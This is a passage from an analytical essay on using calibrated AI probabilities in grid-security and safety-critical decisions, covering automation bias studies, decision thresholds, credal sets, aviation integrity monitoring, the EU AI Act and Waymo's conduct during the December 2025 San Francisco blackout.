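| Task | Average size of conformal set | Gain over no help | Gain over sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All these gains were statistically significant, and they were largest where the conformal set contained a single class. In the emotions task, people given conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people given sets of three. But the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, and in two of the three tasks it was more accurate than the people using the sets. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

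The trial supports the idea that people can use a sign of uncertainty that varies from case to case. No group saw one label with a probability, so the trial can't show whether a set of labels is better than that display. Its tasks also had 10 or 20 classes, and much of the help came from narrowing the choice. A grid classifier has only two classes, so when a set contains both, the operator learns only that the case is doubtful. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* adds that the best way to use a set is not fully defined, so two careful operators could see the same set and reasonably act differently.

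Combining a human with an AI does not guarantee better results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. It did better than either alone when the human was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

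Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller group of comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI explained itself, contrary to the null results above, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that comparisons between different experiments don't establish causes. The same caution applies to their finding that teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task.

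Neither review isolates the effect of stating a probability. Premise 4 also doesn't require the operator and classifier together to perform better than the classifier alone. A utility that must keep a human in charge needs to know whether that person decides better with a probability than with only a label.

### Automation bias among professionals

People who oversee automated systems tend to accept recommendations and disregard evidence against them. This is called *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, presents an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of it. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

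| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience protected readers more fully in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study with nine readers and 20 brain scans. Without AI, inexperienced readers correctly rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, that fell to 7 of 30. Very experienced readers were correct in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the false AI finding.

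A number can mislead people as much as a label. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right next step for a patient in 84.0% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was right and in 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. Residents early in their training were the most affected. A utility that displays poorly calibrated probabilities should therefore expect its operators to act on them.

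Experiments on whether accurate uncertainty estimates protect professionals have been small and inconclusive. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged a model's classification of blood cells, and uncertainty scores alone did not prevent overconfidence in its predictions. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy fell when they saw a heatmap of the image regions behind the AI's answer, and rose again when they saw its diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage. Since the diagnosis and the percentage appeared together, the improvement could have come from either.

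In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. When they also saw the AI's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are improvements only if the trust was warranted, because missing errors also shortens a review.

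Operators' ability to judge how reliable their own decisions are may also matter. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reports that, among radiologists who were about equally accurate without AI, those whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy improved more with it. This is an association, but it suggests that a utility might benefit more from a calibrated classifier if it also trained its operators to assess their own judgments.

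Evidence from control rooms is scarcer still. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) placed 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Its four groups had different combinations of alarm management, on-screen procedures and AI support, so the study can't isolate the effect of a stated probability. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) is closer to the grid example because participants used uncertain forecasts to decide whether to shut off an electric grid. But its 300 participants were members of the public, since the study was designed to compare displays, not to measure expert performance. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a simple display for air traffic controllers but hasn't yet tested it with them. None of these studies makes the comparison that premise 4 needs, between trained grid operators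 who see a calibrated probability and those who see only a label.

### A reviewer who misses one danger in ten

Human review is also less reliable than the cost table assumes, because the engineer who sets up the simulation and interprets the results might miss an insecure state. Suppose the engineer catches 90% of insecure states and never raises a false alarm. A secure state still costs 2. An insecure state costs 12 if the engineer catches it and 1002 otherwise, because the operator then does nothing. The average for an insecure state is $0.9 \cdot 12 + 0.1 \cdot 1002 = 111$, so the expected cost of review is

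$$2(1-p) + 111p = 2 + 109p$$

Immediate redispatch costs 10, so it becomes better than review when $p$ is above $8/109$, or about 0.073, instead of 0.8. The lower threshold, above which review is better than doing nothing, hardly changes. At $p = 0.4$, review was the best choice with a perfect simulation and cost 6. With this engineer it costs 45.6, more than four times as much as redispatching.

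| Share of insecure states caught | Review is the best choice for $p$ between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0020 and 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.0020 and 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.0022 and 0.073 |
| 50% | 0.0040 and 0.016 |

Sending the most doubtful cases to a human is a poor rule if the human is fallible and a cheap precaution is available. The engineer is most useful for states with a small but real risk. If the engineer clears a state that has a 40% probability of being insecure, that probability falls only to about 6%, which is still too high to justify doing nothing. If the initial probability is 0.3%, a clearance lowers it to 0.03%. Both states would be labelled "secure", so an operator who sees only the label can't tell whether the clearance justifies doing nothing.

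The utility also has to measure the catch rate, for instance by mixing states known to be insecure into the engineer's work. If the engineer catches 45 of 50 such states, the true rate could plausibly be between 78% and 97%, which puts the upper threshold between about 0.035 and 0.2. The rate may also be lower in practice than in the test. An engineer who has already seen the label "secure" may look less carefully, and the states that confuse the classifier may confuse the engineer too, as happened to the participants in the income experiment. Recording a judgment before seeing the classifier's output avoids only the first problem.

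### When the operator knows something the classifier does not

Operators often have information that the classifier lacks, which is one reason to keep them in charge. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that when operators have such information, even perfectly calibrated probabilities can lead a sensible person to worse decisions than the available information allows. A sensible person here is someone who, if she would act at given levels of her own and the classifier's confidence in a danger, would also act if either level were higher.

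In an invented example with 10,000 grid states, the classifier gives each state a probability of 0.5% or 2%, and the operator is either calm or worried before she sees the probability. She has no time to run a simulation, so she should redispatch if the true probability is above 1%.

| Operator | Classifier | States | Insecure | Actual frequency | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5% | 7,000 | 5 | 0.07% | Do nothing |
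| Worried | 0.5% | 1,000 | 35 | 3.5% | Redispatch |
| Calm | 2% | 500 | 35 | 7% | Redispatch |
| Worried | 2% | 1,500 | 5 | 0.33% | Do nothing |

The classifier is calibrated, since 40 of the 8,000 states it rates 0.5% likely to be insecure are insecure, as are 40 of the 2,000 it rates at 2%. The operator's worry is also informative, because insecure states are three times as frequent when she is worried. But when both signal danger, a faulty sensor has usually triggered both warnings. When only she is worried, she has typically heard from a repair crew about damage that the classifier can't detect.

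If a worried operator follows the classifier, she redispatches at 2% and does nothing at 0.5%, which is the wrong way round. This costs 50,000 over the 2,500 states that worry her. Redispatching in all of them would cost 25,000, and the best policy would cost 15,000. Over all 10,000 states, a sensible operator does best by redispatching whenever she or the classifier signals danger, which costs 35,000. The best possible policy costs 25,000, but it requires her to do nothing when both signal danger, which few people would consider.

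As a remedy, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the classifier separately for each level of the operator's own confidence. She first records whether she is worried, and the system then displays the frequency for that row of the table. She can redispatch whenever that frequency is above 1%, which lowers her total cost to 25,000. However, the utility needs enough outcomes in every row, and two of the rows contain only five insecure states each.

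To see whether such conflicts occur in practice, the researchers analyzed 15,063 predictions that 471 people had made with a classifier's help in four tasks. In every task, people's confidence rose with the classifier's, however confident they had been at first. They did better than the classifier alone only in the task with the fewest conflicts, recognizing cities in photographs. The tasks also differed in other ways, and the researchers urge caution.

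*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) then tested the idea with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI's probabilities were perfectly calibrated in three of the groups, but in one of these the cards on display were biased so that participants' impressions often clashed with the AI's probabilities.

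When participants' first guess was not the best one, those in the other two groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often, so the conflict between the two sources of information did considerable harm. The proposed remedy has so far undone little of it. A fourth group saw the same misleading cards, but with probabilities recalibrated to participants' own confidence. Their share of best guesses was only about 2 points higher, and the evidence for an improvement was weak when the first guess had been wrong.

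### Presenting a small probability

The wording and scale of a probability can also affect whether an operator uses it correctly. Zhang and colleagues expressed confidence as a number of times out of 10 because earlier research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. But on that scale, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.03 all round to 0 out of 10. A control room needs a larger, fixed denominator, so that the operator compares "1 in 1,000" with "30 in 1,000" rather than "3 in 100".

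The display should also state the probability of danger, because the operator's thresholds refer to that number and "secure, 97%" sounds more reassuring than the equivalent "insecure, 3%". Her training should make clear that 3% is the chance that the grid would not survive the loss of a major component, since she might take it to be the chance of a blackout in the next hour.

Graded alerts are another option. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a driving-simulator study in which drivers responded inappropriately to unnecessary warnings less often with graded alerts than with all-or-nothing alerts, and trusted the graded alerts more. The drivers were distracted, so the result may not apply to an attentive operator. A grid display could similarly show "do nothing", "simulate" or "redispatch", with the probability beside it for the record, and recalculate the action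 whenever costs change.

Operators also need practice. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) recommends that they help develop such systems. If they can't, it recommends that they learn to interpret the uncertainty or get a warning when a prediction is unreliable. It also advises them to trigger a safety barrier when uncertainty is high instead of waiting. On a grid, that rule would waste money whenever the barrier costs more than the expected loss. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), initial confusion about the AI's advice eased with repeated use, and one participant felt "a little more confident" by the third time. Users have to learn how their decisions turned out to know whether that confidence is justified.

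Experience can sometimes substitute for a stated probability. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) found that British air traffic controllers work safely with imperfect tools because they know from daily use, and from each other, when each tool is dependable. A grid operator could learn in the same way where a classifier tends to fail, if it failed often enough for her to notice a pattern. But if it missed an insecure state only once in several years, she would learn little from those misses, and retraining may change where it fails.

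### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses in Annex III includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and of the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A grid classifier that could trigger a redispatch by itself would probably count as high-risk, but the status of one that only advises is less clear.

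Article 13 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to make them transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and to supply instructions that include their level of accuracy. Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act also requires record keeping, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes.

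None of these articles requires calibrated probabilities. A provider could argue that a label, a declared error rate and clear instructions are enough. A utility could reply that its operators can't interpret "secure" correctly without knowing how uncertain that label is in a given case. The Act allows both readings because it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

The requirements also don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start date for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The wording of Article 14 has not changed since its adoption, according to the annotated edition *Article 14*.

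*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act's emphasis on providers, because a system's design and context of use also cause automation bias. The duty to enable awareness is also hard to enforce. A provider can warn about the bias in a manual, but the utility decides how many states an engineer must review in an hour and whether the engineer records a judgment before the classifier's label appears.

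## Decisions that the system takes alone

The fourth premise also covers automatic rules. When a controller opens a circuit breaker within milliseconds, or a driverless car reaches a crossing, no overseer interprets the output. The program applies its rule to a probability exactly as written, which avoids human errors such as treating 3% as "fine" or ignoring alarms out of fatigue. But it can't detect that the rule no longer fits the situation. The designers have to make the judgments an operator would have made on the spot, often years before the situation arises.

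### Thresholds fixed in advance

The designers of an automatic grid controller must decide what each mistake costs, at what probability the controller acts, and what it does when the probability is unreliable. If the controller can only do nothing or redispatch, the threshold is 0.01. The designers can enter that number or connect the controller to current generator prices so that it recalculates the threshold whenever the cost of redispatching changes.

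Recalculating the threshold adds a new way for the system to fail. If a faulty price feed reported a redispatching cost of 500, the threshold would rise to 0.5, and the controller would not act on most dangers. The designers can prevent this by confining the threshold to a fixed range, but they have to anticipate the problem.

A controller also repeats its decision every few seconds. If the probability hovers around 0.01, the controller may order a redispatch, cancel it and order it again. In *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems*, Wang (2026) proves a limit on how often this can happen. Suppose a rule triggers when a signal exceeds $\delta$, the signal drops to $\delta_0$ after each trigger, and it changes by at most $L$ per step. Then at least $(\delta - \delta_0)/L$ steps pass before the next trigger. If redispatching lowers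 the probability to 0.004, and the probability can change by at most 0.001 a minute, at least six minutes pass between redispatches.

Sudden faults weaken this guarantee, because $L$ must cover the largest jump. In Wang's data on aircraft engines, the signal changed by 0.267 per step on average, but 1% of the changes were larger than 4.5.

### Monitors and fallbacks

A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks whether a running system's outputs are still fit to use. It can check that every measurement is within its normal range, that the input is close enough to the training data, or that the members of an ensemble agree. It can also compare outcomes with the stated probabilities, as Valentin's running test does. If a check fails, the system switches to a fallback, a cautious action that the designers chose beforehand. A poorly chosen fallback can make matters worse. Before the Tempe crash,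 Uber's software responded to every emergency by delaying braking for a second.

The right fallback depends on whether the system has a *safe state*, in which it can remain without harming anyone. A train usually has one, because it can stop and the signals keep other trains away. A power grid has none, because shutting it down causes a blackout, and neither does an aircraft in flight, because it can't stop. Such systems need another way to keep operating, such as a conventional controller with wider safety margins, and their owners have to test it regularly so that it works when they need it.

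A fallback can also be gradual. Valentin gives the example of a robot that estimates it is 1.5 meters from the edge of a cliff. If the robot also estimates its uncertainty, its planner can stay farther from the edge when the uncertainty is large and approach only when it is small.

Simeone calls an action "safe" if its result is guaranteed in every state compatible with the observation. Redispatching is safe in this sense because it costs 10 whether or not the grid is secure. However, a monitor that triggers it wastes money unless more than 1% of the states it flags are insecure.

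### When the models disagree

Suppose four of five grid models give a 0.001 probability that the grid is insecure and the fifth gives 0.021. The average is 0.005, and there is no time for a simulation.

| Action | Expected cost at the average probability | Highest expected cost under any model |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 21 |
| Redispatch | 10 | 10 |

A controller that uses the average does nothing. A controller that uses the worst case redispatches.

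The worst-case rule uses a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that the decision-maker considers possible. Formally, the set must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. With two classes, the probability of one class determines the whole distribution, so the set here can be written as the interval from 0.001 to 0.021. The rule selects the action whose highest expected loss over the set is smallest.

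The rule is less extreme than the max-min rule for prediction sets, which is based on the worst class rather than the worst probability. With both classes in the set, doing nothing would have a loss of 1000 under the max-min rule instead of 21. If the controller had time for a simulation, running it would be the best choice under both the average and worst-case rules, with an expected loss of 2.05 on average and 2.21 at worst.

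The average rule costs less in the long run if all five models are equally plausible. The weights don't have to be exactly equal, because the average reaches 0.01 only if the designers give the fifth model a weight of 45%. The worst-case rule ignores the weights. If 99 models gave 0.001 and one gave 0.011, it would still redispatch, at a cost of 10, to avoid an average loss of 1.1. An extra model can widen the interval but never narrow it, so training more models can make the controller more cautious even if the builders have learned nothing new about the grid.

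One argument for the worst-case rule is that the weights are often guesses. If the fifth model is the only one whose training data include storms, its weight during a storm may need to be far higher than 45%. Another is that an automatic controller repeats its mistakes. If it meets 1,000 such states and the fifth model is right about all of them, doing nothing costs 21,000 and redispatching costs 10,000.

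Limited data provide another reason for caution. Simeone considers an agent that estimates the average result of an action from past cases. With many cases, the error in the estimate follows a bell curve centered on zero, so the true result is worse than the estimate about half the time. Suppose the true probability of "insecure" is 0.005, so that the true average cost of doing nothing is 5. Estimates from 10,000 states typically lie between 4.3 and 5.7, and about half of them are too low. Small samples are even more misleading when failures are rare, because a sample of 100 states contains no insecure ones 61% of the time, and the estimated cost is then zero.

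A credal set can correct this if it contains the true distribution with a known probability, say 95%. Whenever it does, the highest expected cost over the set is at least as high as the true expected cost. The true cost therefore exceeds the stated one at most 5% of the time. For $n$ past cases with the same observation, $|S|$ classes and an accepted failure probability of $\delta$, Simeone gives a sufficient distance around the observed frequencies:

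$$r = \sqrt{\frac{|S| \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With two classes and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about $1.48/\sqrt{n}$. If 0.5% of the past states were insecure, the upper end of the interval falls to 0.01 only after about 88,000 states. Until then, the controller has to redispatch every time. The formula requires that many states because it must also hold for frequencies near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. An exact calculation for rare events requires only about 1,200, so the designers' choice of formula can matter more than their choice of rule.

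The interval from the five models has no such guarantee. It only spans their predictions, and because the models were trained on the same records, they could share the same errors. The true probability could be 0.05.

Simeone also shows that the conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, is itself a worst-case rule. It is the highest expected cost possible when the probability of any outcome can rise to at most $1/\alpha$ times its stated value. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a probability of 0.03 can rise to 0.6, so the expected cost of doing nothing is 600, the same as in the direct calculation.

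Worst-case rules can conflict with repeatability. In some problems, the policy with the best worst case chooses between actions at random, because no single action does well under every distribution. The controller above doesn't need to randomize, because redispatching costs the same under every distribution.

### Satellite navigation as a precedent

Aircraft have used automatic uncertainty bounds for decades. An aviation satellite navigation receiver calculates its position and a *protection level*, a bound that the position error should exceed only with a tiny probability. It compares this bound with an *alert limit*, the largest error that is tolerable at the current stage of flight. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the receiver signals that it is unusable, and the crew navigates by other means or breaks off the approach. Engineers call this kind of protection *integrity*.

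The International Civil Aviation Organization sets alert limits of 40 meters horizontally and 50 meters vertically for a basic approach with vertical guidance. It also requires that the probability of the error exceeding a limit without a timely warning be at most 2 in 10 million per approach. For less demanding stages of flight, the maximum is 1 in 10 million per hour.

Suppose the vertical error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 meters. The probability of an error beyond 5.33 standard deviations is about 1 in 10 million, so a protection level set there is 21 meters, and the receiver is usable. If the standard deviation is 10 meters, the protection level is 53 meters and the receiver flags itself as unusable, although the actual error is probably below 10 meters.

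Engineers derive such small probabilities because nobody could confirm them by counting failed approaches. They know the main causes of error, such as satellite clocks and delays in the atmosphere, and they have equations that convert errors in distance into errors in position. The receiver also uses more satellites than it needs, so a faulty one produces a measurement that conflicts with the others. In a common calculation, a satellite fault affects the receiver at most once in 10,000 hours, and the consistency check misses at most 1 fault in 1,000. Together these give at most one undetected fault in 10 million hours. Engineers need far less data to check each of these two rates than they would need to check the combined rate directly.

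Valentin notes that integrity monitoring gets its guarantees from first principles and that learned models have no equivalent, so only testing can support a claim about their calibration. A grid classifier has no equation that converts a sensor error into an error in its 3%, and no list of possible faults with known rates. Its ensemble members can't provide the independent check that spare satellites do, because they share training data. Testing alone can't establish a probability of 1 in 10 million, because failures that rare take too many trials to measure.

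A utility can still copy the form of the rule by having the classifier report an upper bound on the probability of danger and having the controller use a fallback whenever the bound exceeds 0.01. The bound would deserve less trust than a protection level, though a protection level also depends on assumptions, such as that nobody is faking the satellite signals.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

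On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes defer to a remote employee first, requesting confirmation and waiting for the answer. A rule that the designers set beforehand triggers this deferral.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a concentrated spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) in a filing that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours after noon. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers took longer, so some cars waited at dark crossings. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

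Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars driving in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the CPUC's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, probably mistook stops for cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

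The city's account gives a better idea of the harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written also on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, up from six the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a unit on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city admits that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage in its records.

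Stopping is close to a safe state for one car on a quiet street, but not for many cars in an emergency, because they block the people responding to it.

### Many units uncertain at once

Deferral works on ordinary days because cars need help at different times. Suppose 800 cars each send one request an hour, and an employee needs a minute to answer each request. Twenty employees can answer 1,200 requests an hour. If a blackout triples the requests to 2,400, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one has to wait 30 minutes, even though the employees are as fast as before and each request may be reasonable.

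These figures are invented, and Waymo's real staffing isn't public. SFCTA reports that the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars at a hearing in March 2026. The cause of a surge can also weaken the fallback. Waymo had started returning cars to its depot at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power.

A heat wave could do the same to a grid by pushing many areas into unfamiliar states at once. If each area's controller then requests a simulation from the same few engineers, some results will come too late. A late simulation costs 2 and prevents nothing, so requesting one is worse than doing nothing at every probability. The designers therefore need a second rule for when the queue is full, such as redispatching when the probability is above 0.01. That rule assumes that redispatching is available at a cost of 10, so it can fail too if every area redispatches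 at once and the spare generators run out.

Waymo's changes reduce the number of requests. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution during early deployment and was adapting them to its current scale.

Bayes' rule shows why the extra context helps. Suppose a car's cameras report "dark" for 99% of dark signals and 0.1% of working ones. If 1 signal in 1,000 is normally dark, a report of "dark" is right only about half the time, so the car should ask. In a blackout where 90% of signals are dark, the same report is right 99.99% of the time, but a car that doesn't know about the blackout keeps asking unnecessarily. The uncertainty is epistemic, because knowing about the blackout removes most of it for every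 car in the area.

The blackout doesn't show whether calibrated probabilities would have helped, since Waymo's two accounts don't explain how the software decides when to ask for help. But even a car with perfectly calibrated probabilities would have waited if its rule treated a request as having little downside, no matter how long the queue was.

### What regulators did in 2026

In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that regulators should now require evidence that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations. SFMTA asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet, because system-wide risk increases with the number of vehicles.

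California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on April 28, 2026, and their emergency provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local officials can electronically order cars out of an area. Companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets out, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

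Three days after the emergency provisions took effect, Waymo cars were part of the gridlock during the city's Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

The CPUC's review was narrower. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff asked Waymo in May for its procedures during operational disruptions and approved its expansion to more of California in August. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the blackout and warning that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks. Staff rejected the protest as outside the scope of their review because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is responsible for the safety of the cars on the road.

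On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The report does not connect these incidents with the changes after the blackout, but they show the opposite error, in which a car keeps going when it should stop. A designer who makes a car request help less often must therefore check that it still does so when necessary.

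### When uncertainty is the wrong trigger

A system can decide when to call for help using signals other than uncertainty. Wang compared several triggers on simulated NASA data of aircraft engine wear. A small network predicts an engine's condition at every step, and the trigger decides when to consult a large language model, which is slower and more expensive. One trigger used the network's uncertainty about its prediction. Another used an *anomaly score*, which measures how far the engine departs from learned normal behavior, for example by the size of the last prediction error.

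Wang varied the threshold of each trigger and plotted the share of steps that led to a call to the language model against the share of critical events missed. The area under this curve, which is smaller for a better trigger, was 0.014 for the anomaly score and 0.290 for uncertainty. To miss fewer than 5% of critical events, the anomaly score needed calls at 6.2% of steps. A weighted sum of the two signals needed them at 25%, so adding uncertainty made the trigger worse.

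This comparison is evidence against using the spread of a prediction as the only alarm. If all five grid models give a 90% probability that the grid is insecure, they don't disagree, yet the controller should act at once. The comparison is weaker evidence against using a calibrated probability of danger, which would be high in that state. That probability is different from uncertainty about an engine's condition. The comparison comes from one simulated dataset, and Wang leaves open whether the ranking would reverse on other data.

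Calibration still has a use in Wang's framework because it limits the number of misses. Suppose a trigger fires when the stated probability of a critical event is above $\theta$, and the stated probabilities are never off by more than $\epsilon$. Then

$$P(\text{critical and not flagged}) \leq \theta + \epsilon$$

because among the cases left alone, the true frequency can't be higher than that. With a threshold of 0.002 and an error of at most 0.001, at most 0.3% of all grid states are both insecure and unflagged. That sounds strict, but if only 1% of states are insecure, it allows the trigger to miss 30% of them. The bound also requires the largest error, which is much harder to establish than the average that the ECE measures.

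Wang found that uncertainty may also help thresholds adjust themselves. A method that used uncertainty and recent anomaly scores adapted to gradual drift in 103 steps, compared with 148 for a method that used neither. After a sudden change, the two methods took 142 and 201 steps, respectively. Because the faster method used both signals, the gain may not come from uncertainty.

The language model's reviews were fallible. In 20 of 1,600 diagnoses, it rated the problem low or medium severity even though the anomaly score was high. Wang recommends that the system escalate automatically when the anomaly score is high but the model rates the severity as low, and that it send poorly supported diagnoses to a person.

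### What the official guidance asks for

The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, which CISA led with the Australian Signals Directorate, calls for thresholds for returning control to systems without AI, and for safeguards that let an AI system fail without disrupting critical operations. It also advises that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology. A utility that followed this advice could use a trigger like Wang's to get a diagnosis, but not to let the language model decide whether to redispatch.

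The guidance lets the owners choose the thresholds. To follow it, they need something to compare with a threshold. They could use a calibrated probability, but they could also use an anomaly score, a range check or a recent error rate.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) went into more technical detail in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, where it asks developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the conditions they designed the system for, and to tell users how much confidence an output deserves. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Like the human oversight article of the EU AI Act, these assume that a person is involved. They cover systems that assist people or work with them in a team, but not the more advanced automation in which a system decides and acts on its own.
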